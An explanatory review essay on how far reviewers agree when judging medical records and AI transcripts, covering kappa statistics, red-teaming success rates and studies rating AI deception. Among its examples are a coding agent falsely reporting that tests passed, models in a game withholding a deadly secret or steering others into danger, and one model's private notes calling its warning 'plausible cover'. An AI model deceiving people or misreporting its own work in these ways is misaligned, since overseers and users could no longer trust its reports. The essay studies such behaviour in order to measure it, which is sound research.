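Many pairs of doctors disagreed even about whether harm had occurred. Localio and colleagues (1996), in *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care*, examined 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians at 51 New York hospitals. In 971 cases, the two physicians were at opposite extremes on whether an adverse event had occurred. Both found one in only 757 cases. After statistical adjustment, the share of records in which a physician saw at least slight evidence of an adverse event ranged from 9.9% for one physician to 43.7% for another.

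Localio and colleagues also found that physicians agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat. The record of an infection usually includes a fever and a lab result, but a reviewer looking for a missed diagnosis has to imagine what a competent doctor would have noticed. Transcript reviewers may similarly find it harder to tell whether a model should have warned a user than whether it deleted the user's files.

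The New York and Utah figures don't show for certain that negligence is harder to judge than harm. Negligence was much rarer than harm in these records, and rarity alone can lower kappa. Reviewers also have to find an adverse event before they can call it negligent, so any disagreement about harm carries over into their judgments about negligence.

Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, largely avoid both problems. At a Dutch university hospital, a committee of specialists reviews the records of patients who died there. One specialist studies each record and presents it, and the committee decides together. The researchers gave the committee 50 records it had judged some years before, without its earlier verdicts. The committee matched its old verdict on whether there had been an adverse event in 82% of cases (kappa 0.64).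 It then ruled again on preventability in 23 cases and matched its old verdict in 65% of them (kappa 0.32). It had originally called 17 of the 23 preventable and now called 11 preventable, so rarity cannot explain the low kappa.

The committee's consistency seems to have depended on who presented the case. The figures imply that it repeated its ruling on preventability in 10 of 12 cases when the same specialist presented both times, and in 5 of 11 when the presenter changed. (Klein and colleagues report 57% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.64 for the same-presenter cases, but kappa can't exceed raw agreement, so the 57% must be a mistake.) The groups are tiny, but the results fit the idea that each specialist has a fairly stable personal standard and that these standards differ. Klein and colleagues suspect that the disagreement came from the definition of preventability. The committee called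 an event preventable if, in retrospect, certain measures could have prevented it, which doesn't specify how much foresight or effort to expect of the staff.

### Results that do not fit

Doctors also disagree when they only have to decide whether care caused a problem, which suggests that harm isn't simply easier to judge than fault. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, asked 30 physicians to make this judgment about 319 short case reports of patients who had got worse after leaving hospital. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26, about the same as the Harvard figure for negligence. One physician blamed medical care in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. All 30 blamed the disease in seven cases, but there was no case in which all 30 blamed the care. Blaming the care was not rare (40% of ratings did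 so), so rarity doesn't explain the low agreement here either. The physicians' country, experience and history of being sued didn't predict their ratings.

*A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* also reports low agreement. Three pairs of reviewers judged what had caused problems that patients reported after discharge, and their kappas were 0.30, 0.33 and 0.14 before they rated the cases again.

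One likely reason is that "adverse event" combines two questions. Reviewers can mostly look up whether the patient was hurt, but they have to judge whether care caused the injury. Every patient in the study by Forster and colleagues had already had a bad outcome, so reviewers only had to judge the cause. In the Harvard test, neither review found an adverse event in 249 of the 318 records. Many of those were presumably easy to clear because nothing much had happened to the patient, and these easy cases would have raised kappa. However, Forster's physicians also read short summaries instead of full charts, so some of their disagreement could have come from having less evidence.

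In *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, clinicians sorted harms from medicines into preventable and non-preventable ones with kappas of 0.53 to 0.55, which is better than Thomas and colleagues found for whether an adverse event had occurred at all. The three written instruments the clinicians used gave nearly identical answers. The subject may have helped more than the wording, because a drug has a recommended dose and known interactions that a reviewer can check. When the same clinicians had to separate definitely from probably preventable events, kappa fell to between 0.30 and 0.40. *The Canadian Adverse Events Study* (Baker, Norton and Flintoft, 2004) used the Harvard method on more than 4,000 hospital stays and also found only moderate agreement on both harm and preventability.

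| Study | Kappa: did care cause harm? | Kappa: was someone at fault, or was it preventable? |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.24 (negligence) |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.40–0.41 | 0.19–0.23 (negligence) |
| Klein and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.32 (preventability) |
| Forster and colleagues | 0.26 | not asked |
| *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* | not compared | 0.53–0.55 (preventability) |

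*Reliability of medical audit in quality assessment of medical care* warns that kappa depends on how common the finding is, so comparisons down a column are rough. It is safer to compare along a row, and all three studies that measured both questions found a large drop in agreement between them. Preventability is also a looser idea than fault, since an exceptional team might have saved a patient whom an ordinary competent team would have lost.

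The medical results suggest that reviewers of AI transcripts will agree most on whether something bad happened, less on whether the model's action caused it, and least on whether the model should have acted differently. They will probably agree more on the last question when there is a definite rule to check.

### How noisy ratings inflate a rare rate

Disagreement between reviewers does more damage when their judgments are used to count cases, such as deaths from medical error. In 2001, Hayward and Hofer challenged the American estimates of such deaths, using physicians' reviews of 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues reanalysed those reviews in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (2016), along with reviews of 191 older British patients who had died after admission for respiratory complaints. Each reviewer had estimated how likely better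 care was to have prevented the death.

Only about a quarter of the variation in these ratings came from differences between the deaths (23% in the American data and 27% in the British). Differences in how severely reviewers rated accounted for roughly another 15%. The remaining 60% or so was inconsistency that the analysis could not break down further, because no reviewer had read the same record twice. Subtracting each reviewer's severity, as psychometricians recommend, would have removed only a small part of the noise.

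Random errors by reviewers inflate the count of a rare event because there are many more ordinary cases to misjudge. Suppose 100 patients die, and for each death, nine in ten reviewers would say there was a 10% chance that better care could have saved the patient, while the tenth would say 60%. The average estimate is 15% for each death, so a large panel would judge none of them probably preventable. A study with one reviewer per death would still report about 10 as probably preventable, and a study that took the majority vote of three reviewers would report about 3. Missed preventable deaths don't offset these errors, because in this example there are none to miss.

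Reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in 8.6% of individual reviews in the American study and 9.3% in the British study. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the differences between reviewers and the remaining noise, less than 1% of deaths in either country met that standard. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) estimated that a majority vote of three reviewers can overstate the rate of preventable deaths by 50% to 100%, compared with the rate 50 reviewers per case would find. They expect substantial overestimates whenever the true rate is below about 20% and the ratings are unreliable.

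Defenders of the Harvard figures had answers to this. Brennan and colleagues were reassured by the similar totals in their two reviews. But two equally noisy reviews will tend to produce similar totals whether or not the totals are right, and these two seldom found negligence in the same records. In a reply printed in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2001), one of the Harvard researchers similarly argued that Hayward and Hofer's estimate of preventable deaths was 6%, close to the Harvard study's 8%, before they allowed for patients who would soon have died anyway. He also suspected their reviewers of bias. He argued that most doctors had by then heard the Harvard numbers and disliked them, so many reviewers probably wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not so bad. That could be true, and correcting for random noise would not reveal it.

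Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, tried to estimate both the true rate of preventable deaths and the noise in reviewers' ratings. They studied all 480 deaths over three months at the Ottawa Hospital. A physician and a nurse each summarised the patient's record, and another physician combined the summaries into one account that described possible shortcomings without judging them. Four physicians, chosen at random from a pool of 13, then rated each death from 0 (not preventable at all) to 100 (completely preventable). The reliability of a single rating was 0.14, even though all four had read the same account.

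The team then used latent class analysis, which sorts cases into groups that nobody can observe directly. It assumes that every death belongs to one of two hidden classes, each with its own typical spread of ratings. A computer searches for the class sizes and spreads that best reproduce the pattern of agreement among the four reviewers. High ratings given purely by accident would fall on random deaths, so when several reviewers give high ratings to the same deaths, the model treats those deaths as really different from the rest.

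Kobewka and colleagues' analysis sorted the deaths into two classes and put 8.4% in the one they labelled "possibly preventable". They chose this cautious label because a reviewer had a 50% chance of rating the preventability of a death in that class at 25 or below, and only a 25% chance of rating it above 50. The team therefore thinks that only some of the 8.4% were preventable, but could not say how many. Thirty-one deaths were more likely to belong to this class than to the other. For only four of them, at least half the reviewers thought both that better hospital care could have helped to prevent the death and that the patient would probably have been alive three months later.

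The Canadian results also show that correcting for noise can raise a rate. Only 2.6% of the individual ratings were above 50, while the model's class contained 8.4% of deaths. The first figure is lower because, by the model's estimates, reviewers missed deaths in this class far more often than they wrongly flagged others. In the study by Forster and colleagues, where reviewers often blamed care, the raw rate was 40% and the latent class estimate was 46%. Noise inflates a rate only when false alarms outnumber misses, which is likely for a rare event but not certain.

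Latent class analysis, like the correction for severity, cannot remove a mistake that all the reviewers share. For example, every reviewer in Ottawa knew that the patient had died, and Kobewka and colleagues think this knowledge may have raised the ratings.

Even if reviewers' estimates contained no noise, counting only deaths above a cut-off could give the wrong total. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, imagine 100 deaths, each with a 20% chance of having been avoidable. About 20 of those patients would have lived with better care, but a study that counts only deaths above 50% would report none. If each chance were 60%, the study would report 100 instead of 60. This complicates the finding that fewer than 1% of deaths were probably preventable. In the same data, reviewers' average estimate was 12.4%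 in the American study and 17.5% in the British one. Taken literally, these averages would mean that better care could have saved more than one in ten of the patients who died.

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues reject reading reviewers' percentages as literal probabilities, since there is no evidence that they match real chances. They would ask reviewers to rate the quality of care and stop trying to count avoidable deaths. Someone reporting on AI transcripts faces the same choice. The share of transcripts that reviewers rate as more likely than not deceptive can differ greatly from the average probability they assign, and readers cannot work out one figure from the other.

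Rankings are even less reliable when they are based on few cases. Abel and Lyratzopoulos criticised a British government plan to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. If about 5% of those deaths were preventable, as earlier work had found, there would be about 100 preventable deaths across about 160 hospitals. With an average of less than one such death per hospital, even perfect reviewers could not rank them. The same problem would arise if AI models were compared on a handful of serious incidents.

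### How far charts resemble transcripts

Reviewers judge clinicians by charts that the clinicians wrote themselves, and clinicians leave things out. Brennan and colleagues thought medical records were a poor source of information on negligence that causes no injury, and noted that a patient's request for limited care might not be recorded. A complete transcript contains every command the model issued and every result it received, so reviewers should find it easier to agree on what a model did than on what a doctor did.

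Some parts of a transcript, however, are the model's own account of what it did. The coding agent's report that all 42 tests pass is like a doctor's note that an examination was normal, while the list of commands is more like a laboratory printout. A reviewer who relies on the agent's closing summary is, like a doctor reading a patient's chart, relying on someone's description of their own work.

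Neither a patient record nor a model transcript contains the thinking behind the decisions. Medical reviewers can ask the people involved. The nurse in Ottawa interviewed staff when a case was unclear, and the Dutch committee consulted the doctors before ruling. A reviewer can also question a model, but the answer is newly generated text, which may have little to do with the processing that produced the original behaviour.

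Hospital charts record consequences better than transcripts do. A chart usually follows the patient at least to discharge or death, so the reviewer can see complications such as an infection or a second operation. A transcript often stops when the session ends, before anyone has used the code or followed the advice. The good agreement on harm in some chart studies may therefore depend on information that transcript reviewers don't have. Forster's physicians, who worked from brief reports about patients who had already gone home, may be a closer comparison to transcript reviewers.

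Transcript reviewers have an advantage over doctors in judging what caused a harm, because the task can be run again. Nobody can treat a dead patient again without the error, so doctors have to imagine whether the death was preventable. A developer can restore the agent's starting files, run the task another 50 times with one instruction changed or one tool repaired, and count how often the false report comes back. This works less well for incidents in the outside world, where the websites and the user's replies may be impossible to recreate. A model's output also varies from run to run, so the reruns show how often it tends to make the error and may never reproduce the original act.

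Rerunning the model cannot show what it should have done, because that depends on a standard. In medicine, the study with the 18 warning signs used accepted practice as its standard, defined as "the current level of expected performance for the average practitioner" or system managing the condition. Physicians spend years learning that level, and their kappas for negligence were still around 0.2. Standards for model conduct are newer and each developer writes its own, so two reviewers may disagree because they have different rules in mind. But a developer can write a rule as definite as a drug dose, such as never reporting a test result without having run the test. Agreement on breaches of that rule could easily be better than doctors' agreement on negligence has ever been.

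The medical studies are least useful on the question of intent. Their reviewers only had to decide whether the care fell short, and a doctor can be negligent while trying hard to help. The equivalent question about the coding agent is whether it should have run the tests before reporting on them. No reviewer in these studies had to judge anything like whether the agent knew it hadn't run the tests and wanted the programmer to believe it had.

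## How far reviewers agree that a model's output is harmful

In most studies, reviewers read a short exchange with a chatbot and decide whether the reply is harmful. Reported agreement ranges from barely above chance to nearly perfect. Much of that variation seems to come from how researchers word the question, which outputs they include and whom they ask.

### An early test without a definition

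*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation, a practice called red teaming. After each conversation, the crowdworker rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the assistant "say something bad". Three other people then rated 1,000 of the transcripts on the same scale.

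Fleiss's kappa across the four raters was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as successes and lower ratings as failures, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the rater who had held the conversation.

The researchers chose not to define "harmful" because they considered it complex and subjective. One rater might count a crude joke as harmful while another reserved the word for something like bomb instructions, so they could give the same transcript a 4 and a 0 without either misreading the task. Some raters may also have lacked the knowledge to judge. Telling whether a methamphetamine recipe would work takes some knowledge of chemistry, and Anthropic did not know which crowdworkers had it. Unlike the person who had held the conversation, the three reviewers shared a Slack channel where they could ask questions and compare examples, which may be why they agreed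 better among themselves.

### From five points to two

Reducing a scale to yes or no can raise agreement because Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the scores. It counts scores of 3 and 4 as a complete disagreement, just like scores of 0 and 4.

Measured agreement can rise when scores are grouped into harmful and not harmful, even if the scores themselves stay the same. Suppose two reviewers rate 100 transcripts. They both give a 0 to 30 of them and a 4 to another 20. Their scores differ by one point on the other 50, with 0 and 1 on 20 transcripts, 3 and 4 on 20, and 2 and 3 on 10. Within each of these groups, each reviewer gives the higher score half the time. The reviewers match on 50% of transcripts, chance agreement is 28.5%, and kappa is 0.30. If a score of 3 or more counts as harmful and anything lower as not harmful, they disagree only on the 10 transcripts scored 2 and 3. Agreement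 is then 90%, chance agreement is 50.5%, and kappa is 0.80.

Using fewer categories raises both the observed agreement between reviewers and the agreement expected by chance, so kappa improves only if the change removes enough disagreements. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic-language models, two annotators judged 1,440 responses, and kappa rose from 0.60 with three categories to 0.71 with two.

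Converting the scale to yes or no removes the distinction between an insult and instructions for a weapon, and makes the harm rate depend on the cutoff. In the worked example, the two reviewers call an average of 45% of transcripts harmful with a cutoff of 3, and 30% with a cutoff of 4. A weighted kappa, or an alpha that accounts for the order of the ratings, would keep the full scale and count near misses as partial agreement.

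Reviewers sometimes disagree about how to rate a reply even though they agree it is harmless. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated replies on a five-point harm scale, with refusals recorded as a separate level 0. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 overall, and the most common disagreement was whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer. Alpha also varied by model, from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o. If a model mostly refuses or answers harmlessly, raters have little else to disagree about, which could explain part of that gap.

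### What the high-agreement studies asked

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.86 among three annotators on 100 responses to harmful requests, far above Anthropic's figures. However, the annotators were judging whether the model did what was asked, not how harmful the content was. They gave a response a 1 if it showed that the model understood the request and answered it completely, clearly and on topic, and a 0 otherwise. The paper's automated grader, which applies the same criterion, also marked all of GPT-4's answers to 100 harmless instructions, such as how to make a scrapbook, as successes, as the researchers intended.

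Huang and colleagues had first removed responses with phrases such as "I'm sorry", because almost any method can classify a plain refusal. Removing easy cases normally lowers agreement, but here it also made successes less rare, which tends to raise kappa. The narrow question probably explains most of the difference from Anthropic's result.

Agreement is also higher on clearer items. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, human annotators agreed with a GPT-4o judge with a kappa of 0.71 on harmful instructions and 0.56 on deliberately ambiguous prompts. But reviewers can still agree on ambiguous cases. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts reviewed the actions of AI agents that operate phones, and the published figures imply that they agreed on 34 of 40 borderline cases, with a kappa of 0.75. They had a written safety protocol and a separate label for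 incomplete or misdirected actions, so they did not have to call a failed action either safe or unsafe. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is wide, from 0.57 to 0.91.

Agreement figures also depend on whether researchers calculate them before or after split votes are resolved. The two experts on phone agents labeled independently, and the researchers calculated agreement before a third expert settled the differences. The *SalamahBench* figures also come from before adjudication. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three AI safety specialists discussed ambiguous cases until they reached consensus. The paper reports a kappa of 0.74 on samples where the three had at first given three different labels. If all three labels differ on every sample, observed agreement is zero and kappa cannot be positive. The 0.74 must therefore describe something other than those first votes, presumably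 the labels after discussion, and it does not show how often the specialists would agree when working alone.

Expertise and a shared rubric do not guarantee agreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people in distress. The intraclass correlations for the eight things they rated ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists agreed most about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and least about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake matters most. The gaps between their ratings reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale and were consistent in direction. In interviews, the psychiatrists described three different approaches to clinical work, one that put safety first, one that aimed to keep the person engaged, and one that started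 from the person's culture.

If one psychiatrist wants the chatbot to give a crisis number at once and another wants it to keep the person talking, they may score the same reply 5 and 1. The average is 3, though neither psychiatrist thinks the reply is mediocre. Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging scores nor hiring more experts would solve this.

There were only three psychiatrists, so each approach may reflect one person's views rather than a school of thought. Intraclass correlations also fall when the items are similar, so if the chatbots mostly gave similar, adequate answers, the low figures would exaggerate the disagreement. Still, the contrast with *JailMeter* is instructive because its annotators could compare a response with the request, while the psychiatrists had to predict how a stranger at risk would take it.

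### One strict coder

In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) studied whether models would write disinformation in English and Spanish for the United States and in English and Hindi for India. Four of the authors checked 200 outputs, with two people scoring the 100 for each country. They discussed a five-point rubric with two worked examples for every score, then scored the outputs independently. With a GPT-4o judge included as a third rater, Fleiss's kappa was 0.96 for the American outputs and 0.65 for the Indian ones.

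One of the two coders for India agreed with the model judge on every output. The other was much more reluctant to call an output a violation. On the five-point rubric, a 1 or 2 meant the model had refused, or had given a warning or neutral information instead. A 3 meant it had followed the instruction but written something unobjectionable. A 4 or 5 meant the text probably or definitely broke the developer's usage policy, and only those scores counted as a success. When the researchers lowered the threshold for success from 4 to 3, kappa rose to 0.985. All three raters therefore agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had followed the instruction, but they disagreed about whether the result was objectionable.

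Different people coded the two countries, so the lower figure for India does not show that Indian disinformation is harder to judge. With a different second coder, the Indian figure might have been as high as the American one. The result also does not show that the strict coder was wrong, since one of the two raters who disagreed with that coder was a language model. The American coders belonged to the team that wrote the rubric and chose its examples, and outsiders who had only the written rubric might agree less.

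### More than 100 verdicts on each conversation

Two or three ratings per conversation are too few to show whether a rater who disagrees holds an unusual view or one shared by a large minority. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings to try to distinguish the two. In the smaller of their two sets, 123 people in the United States each judged all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. In the larger set, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. In every conversation, a person had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply.

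The researchers counted a rater's verdict as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of the questions. In the smaller set of 350 conversations, just over 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Trust and safety experts also labelled these conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. The crowd's majority vote therefore put the share of unsafe conversations 26 percentage points below the experts' figure.

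*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) used the smaller set to test whether people from the same demographic group judge safety similarly. It divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means that membership makes no difference. White men had an agreement of 0.218 with one another and 0.173 with other raters, a ratio of 1.26, and chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Race and ethnicity made a significant difference, and race combined with gender made a larger one, but neither age nor gender did alone.

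The researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic labels among the raters and recalculated the ratios to see how easily such values could arise by chance. They also corrected for having run many tests. Only two results for these conversations remained statistically significant after the correction, the White men's ratio and the Latine women's high agreement with other raters. The pool included nine White men and twelve Latine women, so both findings need repeating with more people.

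Agreement was low within every group. Even Latine women, who agreed with one another most, had an alpha of only 0.24, and Asian women had 0.07. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that alpha exaggerates disagreement when a large pool of raters mostly answers "safe". But if these figures are roughly right, knowing a rater's race and gender barely helps a researcher predict how that person will judge a particular conversation. A balanced panel will include some real differences of outlook, but they won't explain most of the disagreement.

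### Values, vague wording and carelessness

Treating disagreement as information assumes that at least some of it reflects stable differences between reviewers. Kraus and Kroll count both mistakes and unclear guidelines as noise, but Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate the two because the remedies differ. Better training and quality control can reduce mistakes, while unclear guidelines need rewriting. When reviewers hold different values, someone has to decide whose views should count.

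Some of the disagreement in DICES came from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters (15%) for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That check catches only the obvious cases, and because a single "yes" makes a conversation unsafe, the remaining mistakes add up. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" 1% of the time on each of 16 questions would label about 15% of safe conversations unsafe.

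Examples of vague wording are easy to find, although its extent is harder to measure. Oesterling and colleagues mention a policy against "offensive language" that does not say whether a teacher may quote it. They also describe annotators who are told to judge only the model's reply but judge the whole exchange, and so label a polite refusal of a vile request "unsafe". Two reviewers who give different labels for either reason may still have the same views about harm.

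The best evidence that two reviewers consistently differ in strictness is that the same one marks the exchange as harmful in most of their disagreements. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 exchanges and agreed on 92.6%, with a kappa of 0.66. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. It follows that both marked 93, the first alone marked 68, and the second alone marked 10. If they had been equally strict and had differed only through random mistakes, the 78 disagreements would have split about evenly. Their totals differ by 58, so they had to disagree on at least that many exchanges. About three quarters of their disagreement therefore came from a difference in strictness.

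The strict coder for India and the three psychiatrists fit the same pattern. But a steady difference in people's thresholds for harm could come from their values or from how they interpreted the wording. The person who marked 161 exchanges may care more about harm, or may have read "harmful" to include content that the other person thought the instructions excluded.

Oesterling and colleagues build a small statistical model of each reviewer. They use software to mark which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text. They then fit a simple rule that predicts the reviewer's verdicts from those concepts and assumes that a text is safe unless something in it counts against it. For language models acting as annotators, the rules predicted more than 80% of verdicts. Applied to DICES, the method found signs of misread instructions and differences in which dangers demographic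 groups prioritized. Predictability distinguishes a reviewer who follows a rule from one who clicks at random, but it doesn't show whether the rule reflects firm convictions or a consistent misunderstanding of the instructions. Oesterling and colleagues also acknowledge that ambiguity in a policy is hard to separate from differences in values, because clarifying a vague policy requires choosing between values.

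The evidence partly supports the view that disagreement is information. Reviewers differ in lasting ways, and some of those differences are large enough to change a result. It is still unknown how much of this is conviction rather than error, and Aroyo and colleagues and Prabhakaran and colleagues both acknowledge that they have not separated the two. DICES contains only one verdict from each rater on each conversation, so it cannot be used to measure how much of the disagreement is random. Asking raters to explain their verdicts might help to separate disagreements about values from disagreements about wording, although Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision.

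### What the standard does to a published harm rate

Red-teaming papers usually report a success rate, which is the share of attempts to get a harmful output that an evaluator judges successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 such papers. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model.

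Wan and colleagues then gave eight of these evaluators the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two Llama models. The evaluators included a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four prompts for a GPT-4o judge. The first author had labelled 48 of the responses as successes. All eight evaluators judged 918 responses unsuccessful and 10 successful, and they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the author's 48. They therefore agreed on nearly nine-tenths of the responses but disagreed on most of those that determined the success rate. For a single model, that rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator.

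Even one judge's scores gave different success rates depending on the cutoff. The rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more on a five-point scale counted as a success, and 1.3% when only a 5 counted, as in some papers.

The choice of evaluator could also change which of two models appeared safer. By the author's labels, Llama-2 and Llama-3 were about equally vulnerable, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier put them at 4.4% and 1.9%, partly because it failed to flag 14 of Llama-3's replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

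Some differences between evaluators were not errors. When asked for fake news, one model wrote a story about pirates who demanded their victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues think evaluators give different weight to whether the model complied and whether its output could do damage. Their own written criterion also combines these two questions. For requests about weapons or hacking, any steps towards the goal count as a success even if they would not work, while fake news has to be believable enough to cause harm. Only one person applied this criterion, so the study doesn't measure how far people would agree on it. That person also found it hard to judge claims about unfamiliar countries, and might have accepted an invented claim as plausible.

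Other studies show similar shifts. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look up documents before answering, three automated safety judges flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the same set of outputs. Pairs of judges agreed with kappas of only 0.47 to 0.66, so they often flagged different outputs despite their similar totals. In Huang and colleagues' data, annotators counted 22% of responses as successes. The published error rates imply that one existing evaluator would have reported about 92% and another about 8%. The first accepted almost any reply that went along with the request, while the second required the reply to be specific and convincing.

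| Same outputs | What differed | Share judged harmful or successful |
|---|---|---|
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Two human annotators | 9.8% and 15.3% |
| Aroyo and colleagues | Crowd majority and experts | 26 percentage points higher for the experts |
| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | Three automated judges | 14%, 17% and 20% |
| Wan and colleagues | Two cutoffs for one model judge | 1.3% and 4.6% |
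| Huang and colleagues | Two automated evaluators | About 8% and 92% |

A reported drop in harmful output from 15% to 10% could come from improving the model or from replacing the annotator who flagged 15.3% of exchanges with the one who flagged 9.8%. The two figures are comparable only if the same standard produced both. Large differences are more reliable. With all eight of Wan and colleagues' evaluators, one way of eliciting harmful output worked better than another by 58 to 91 percentage points. None of the evaluators or cutoffs they tried would have hidden a gap that large, but a gap of two or three points between models could appear, disappear or reverse depending on which were used.

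## How far reviewers agree about deception and intent

A reviewer can judge that instructions for making a weapon are harmful without considering the model's knowledge or intent. Deception is harder to judge from the text alone because, under most definitions, it also depends on the model's knowledge and often on its intent.

### What a reviewer has to infer

In the everyday sense of the word, saying that the coding agent "deceived" the programmer about its 42 passing tests means that the report was false, that the agent had the information to know this, and that misleading the programmer served some aim.

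Each claim can be wrong. The report may have been true, with the evidence missing from an incomplete log. An agent that ends every report with a cheerful line about tests may have had no aim in writing it. The agent could also have made an honest mistake, if software had condensed the early part of a long session and left out that the tests never ran.

A reviewer can check a statement against the log to see whether it was false. Establishing what the model knew is harder, because the transcript may show that a fact appeared at message 40 but not whether it influenced what the model wrote at message 300. Establishing what the model was trying to do is harder still because, like judging from a hospital chart whether harm was preventable, it depends on what would have happened under different circumstances.

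### Rubrics that leave out the aim

Many researchers write rubrics that don't require anyone to judge the model's intent, as in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring whether a model knowingly chose to deceive, from its text alone, is still an open problem. They add that knowing whether it did would not show how it misled people. Their reviewers looked for invented facts, omitted risks and vague wording that masked a problem.

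Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, use a broader definition of deception, which can include saying nothing. In their game, four AI agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and an agent that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent receives a private message naming the death room, so reviewers don't have to judge whether it knew. That agent counts as deceptive if it neither shares the information nor uses it to help the others.

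By this standard, the eight models they tested were deceptive in 73% of games. Some models' rates depend heavily on this definition. Grok 4.6 was deceptive in every game, but in 69% it only kept quiet or went along with another agent's plan that sent someone to the death room. If those games didn't count, its rate would fall to 31%. Claude Opus 5's rate would stay at 90% or more, because it usually proposed the death room to another agent itself.

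A rubric that leaves out a model's aim can also make the model look more honest than it was. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 told the others that the death room "feels risky". In its private notes, which the rubric excludes, it described the "gut feeling" as "plausible cover" for what it knew. The statement counted as honest under the rubric because the model had warned the others, although it misled them about how it knew.

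Other researchers put more weight on what the model knew. *LH-Deception* (2025) separates falsification from hallucination, where a model makes a false statement by mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gave its two annotators the relevant policy facts along with each dialogue, so they did not have to guess what was true.

### When the task supplies the facts and the motive

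Agreement is highest when the reviewers have little to infer. Cai and colleagues had two experts in AI deception independently judge 600 short outputs from the model DeepSeek-R1. The prompts state the truth and then push the model to misrepresent it. One prompt casts the model as a publicist who has agreed to invent a health problem to excuse a celebrity's absences. The model wrote that it needed a "believable health-related excuse", then wrote a tweet about exhaustion and dehydration. A reviewer can see the truth, the request to lie, the plan and the lie together.

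The two experts agreed on deception with a kappa of 0.87 for the model's written thoughts and 0.84 for its responses. They labeled 39.5% of the thoughts and 47.3% of the responses deceptive, so a shortage of deceptive cases did not lower kappa.

Education was the exception, with a kappa of 0.55 for the responses. The published percentages imply that the experts disagreed on 49 of the 600 responses, and that 26 of those 49 were in education, which supplied only a fifth of the responses. Deception was about as common there as elsewhere. Cai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of telling strategic vagueness from the simplification that teachers routinely use. An explanation that leaves out a complication to help a student can look just like one that leaves it out to hide a problem, because the difference is in the purpose. The experts therefore agreed least where they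 had to judge why information was missing, even though the rubric was about the information itself.

Reviewers disagreed on only 14 of the model's thoughts about education, compared with 26 of its responses. The thoughts may have made the purpose clearer. They were also less often deceptive (23%, against 43% of the responses), which could have left fewer borderline cases.

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.79 for a version of the game *Among Us* in which two of the eight players are secretly "imposters" who try to eliminate the others without being caught. The reviewers knew who the imposters were, and the rules gave the imposters a reason to deceive. The logs also included private notes in which the imposters stated why they acted as they did. The reviewers therefore had to decide which of 23 kinds of deception had occurred at each step, but seldom whether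 the imposter wanted to deceive.

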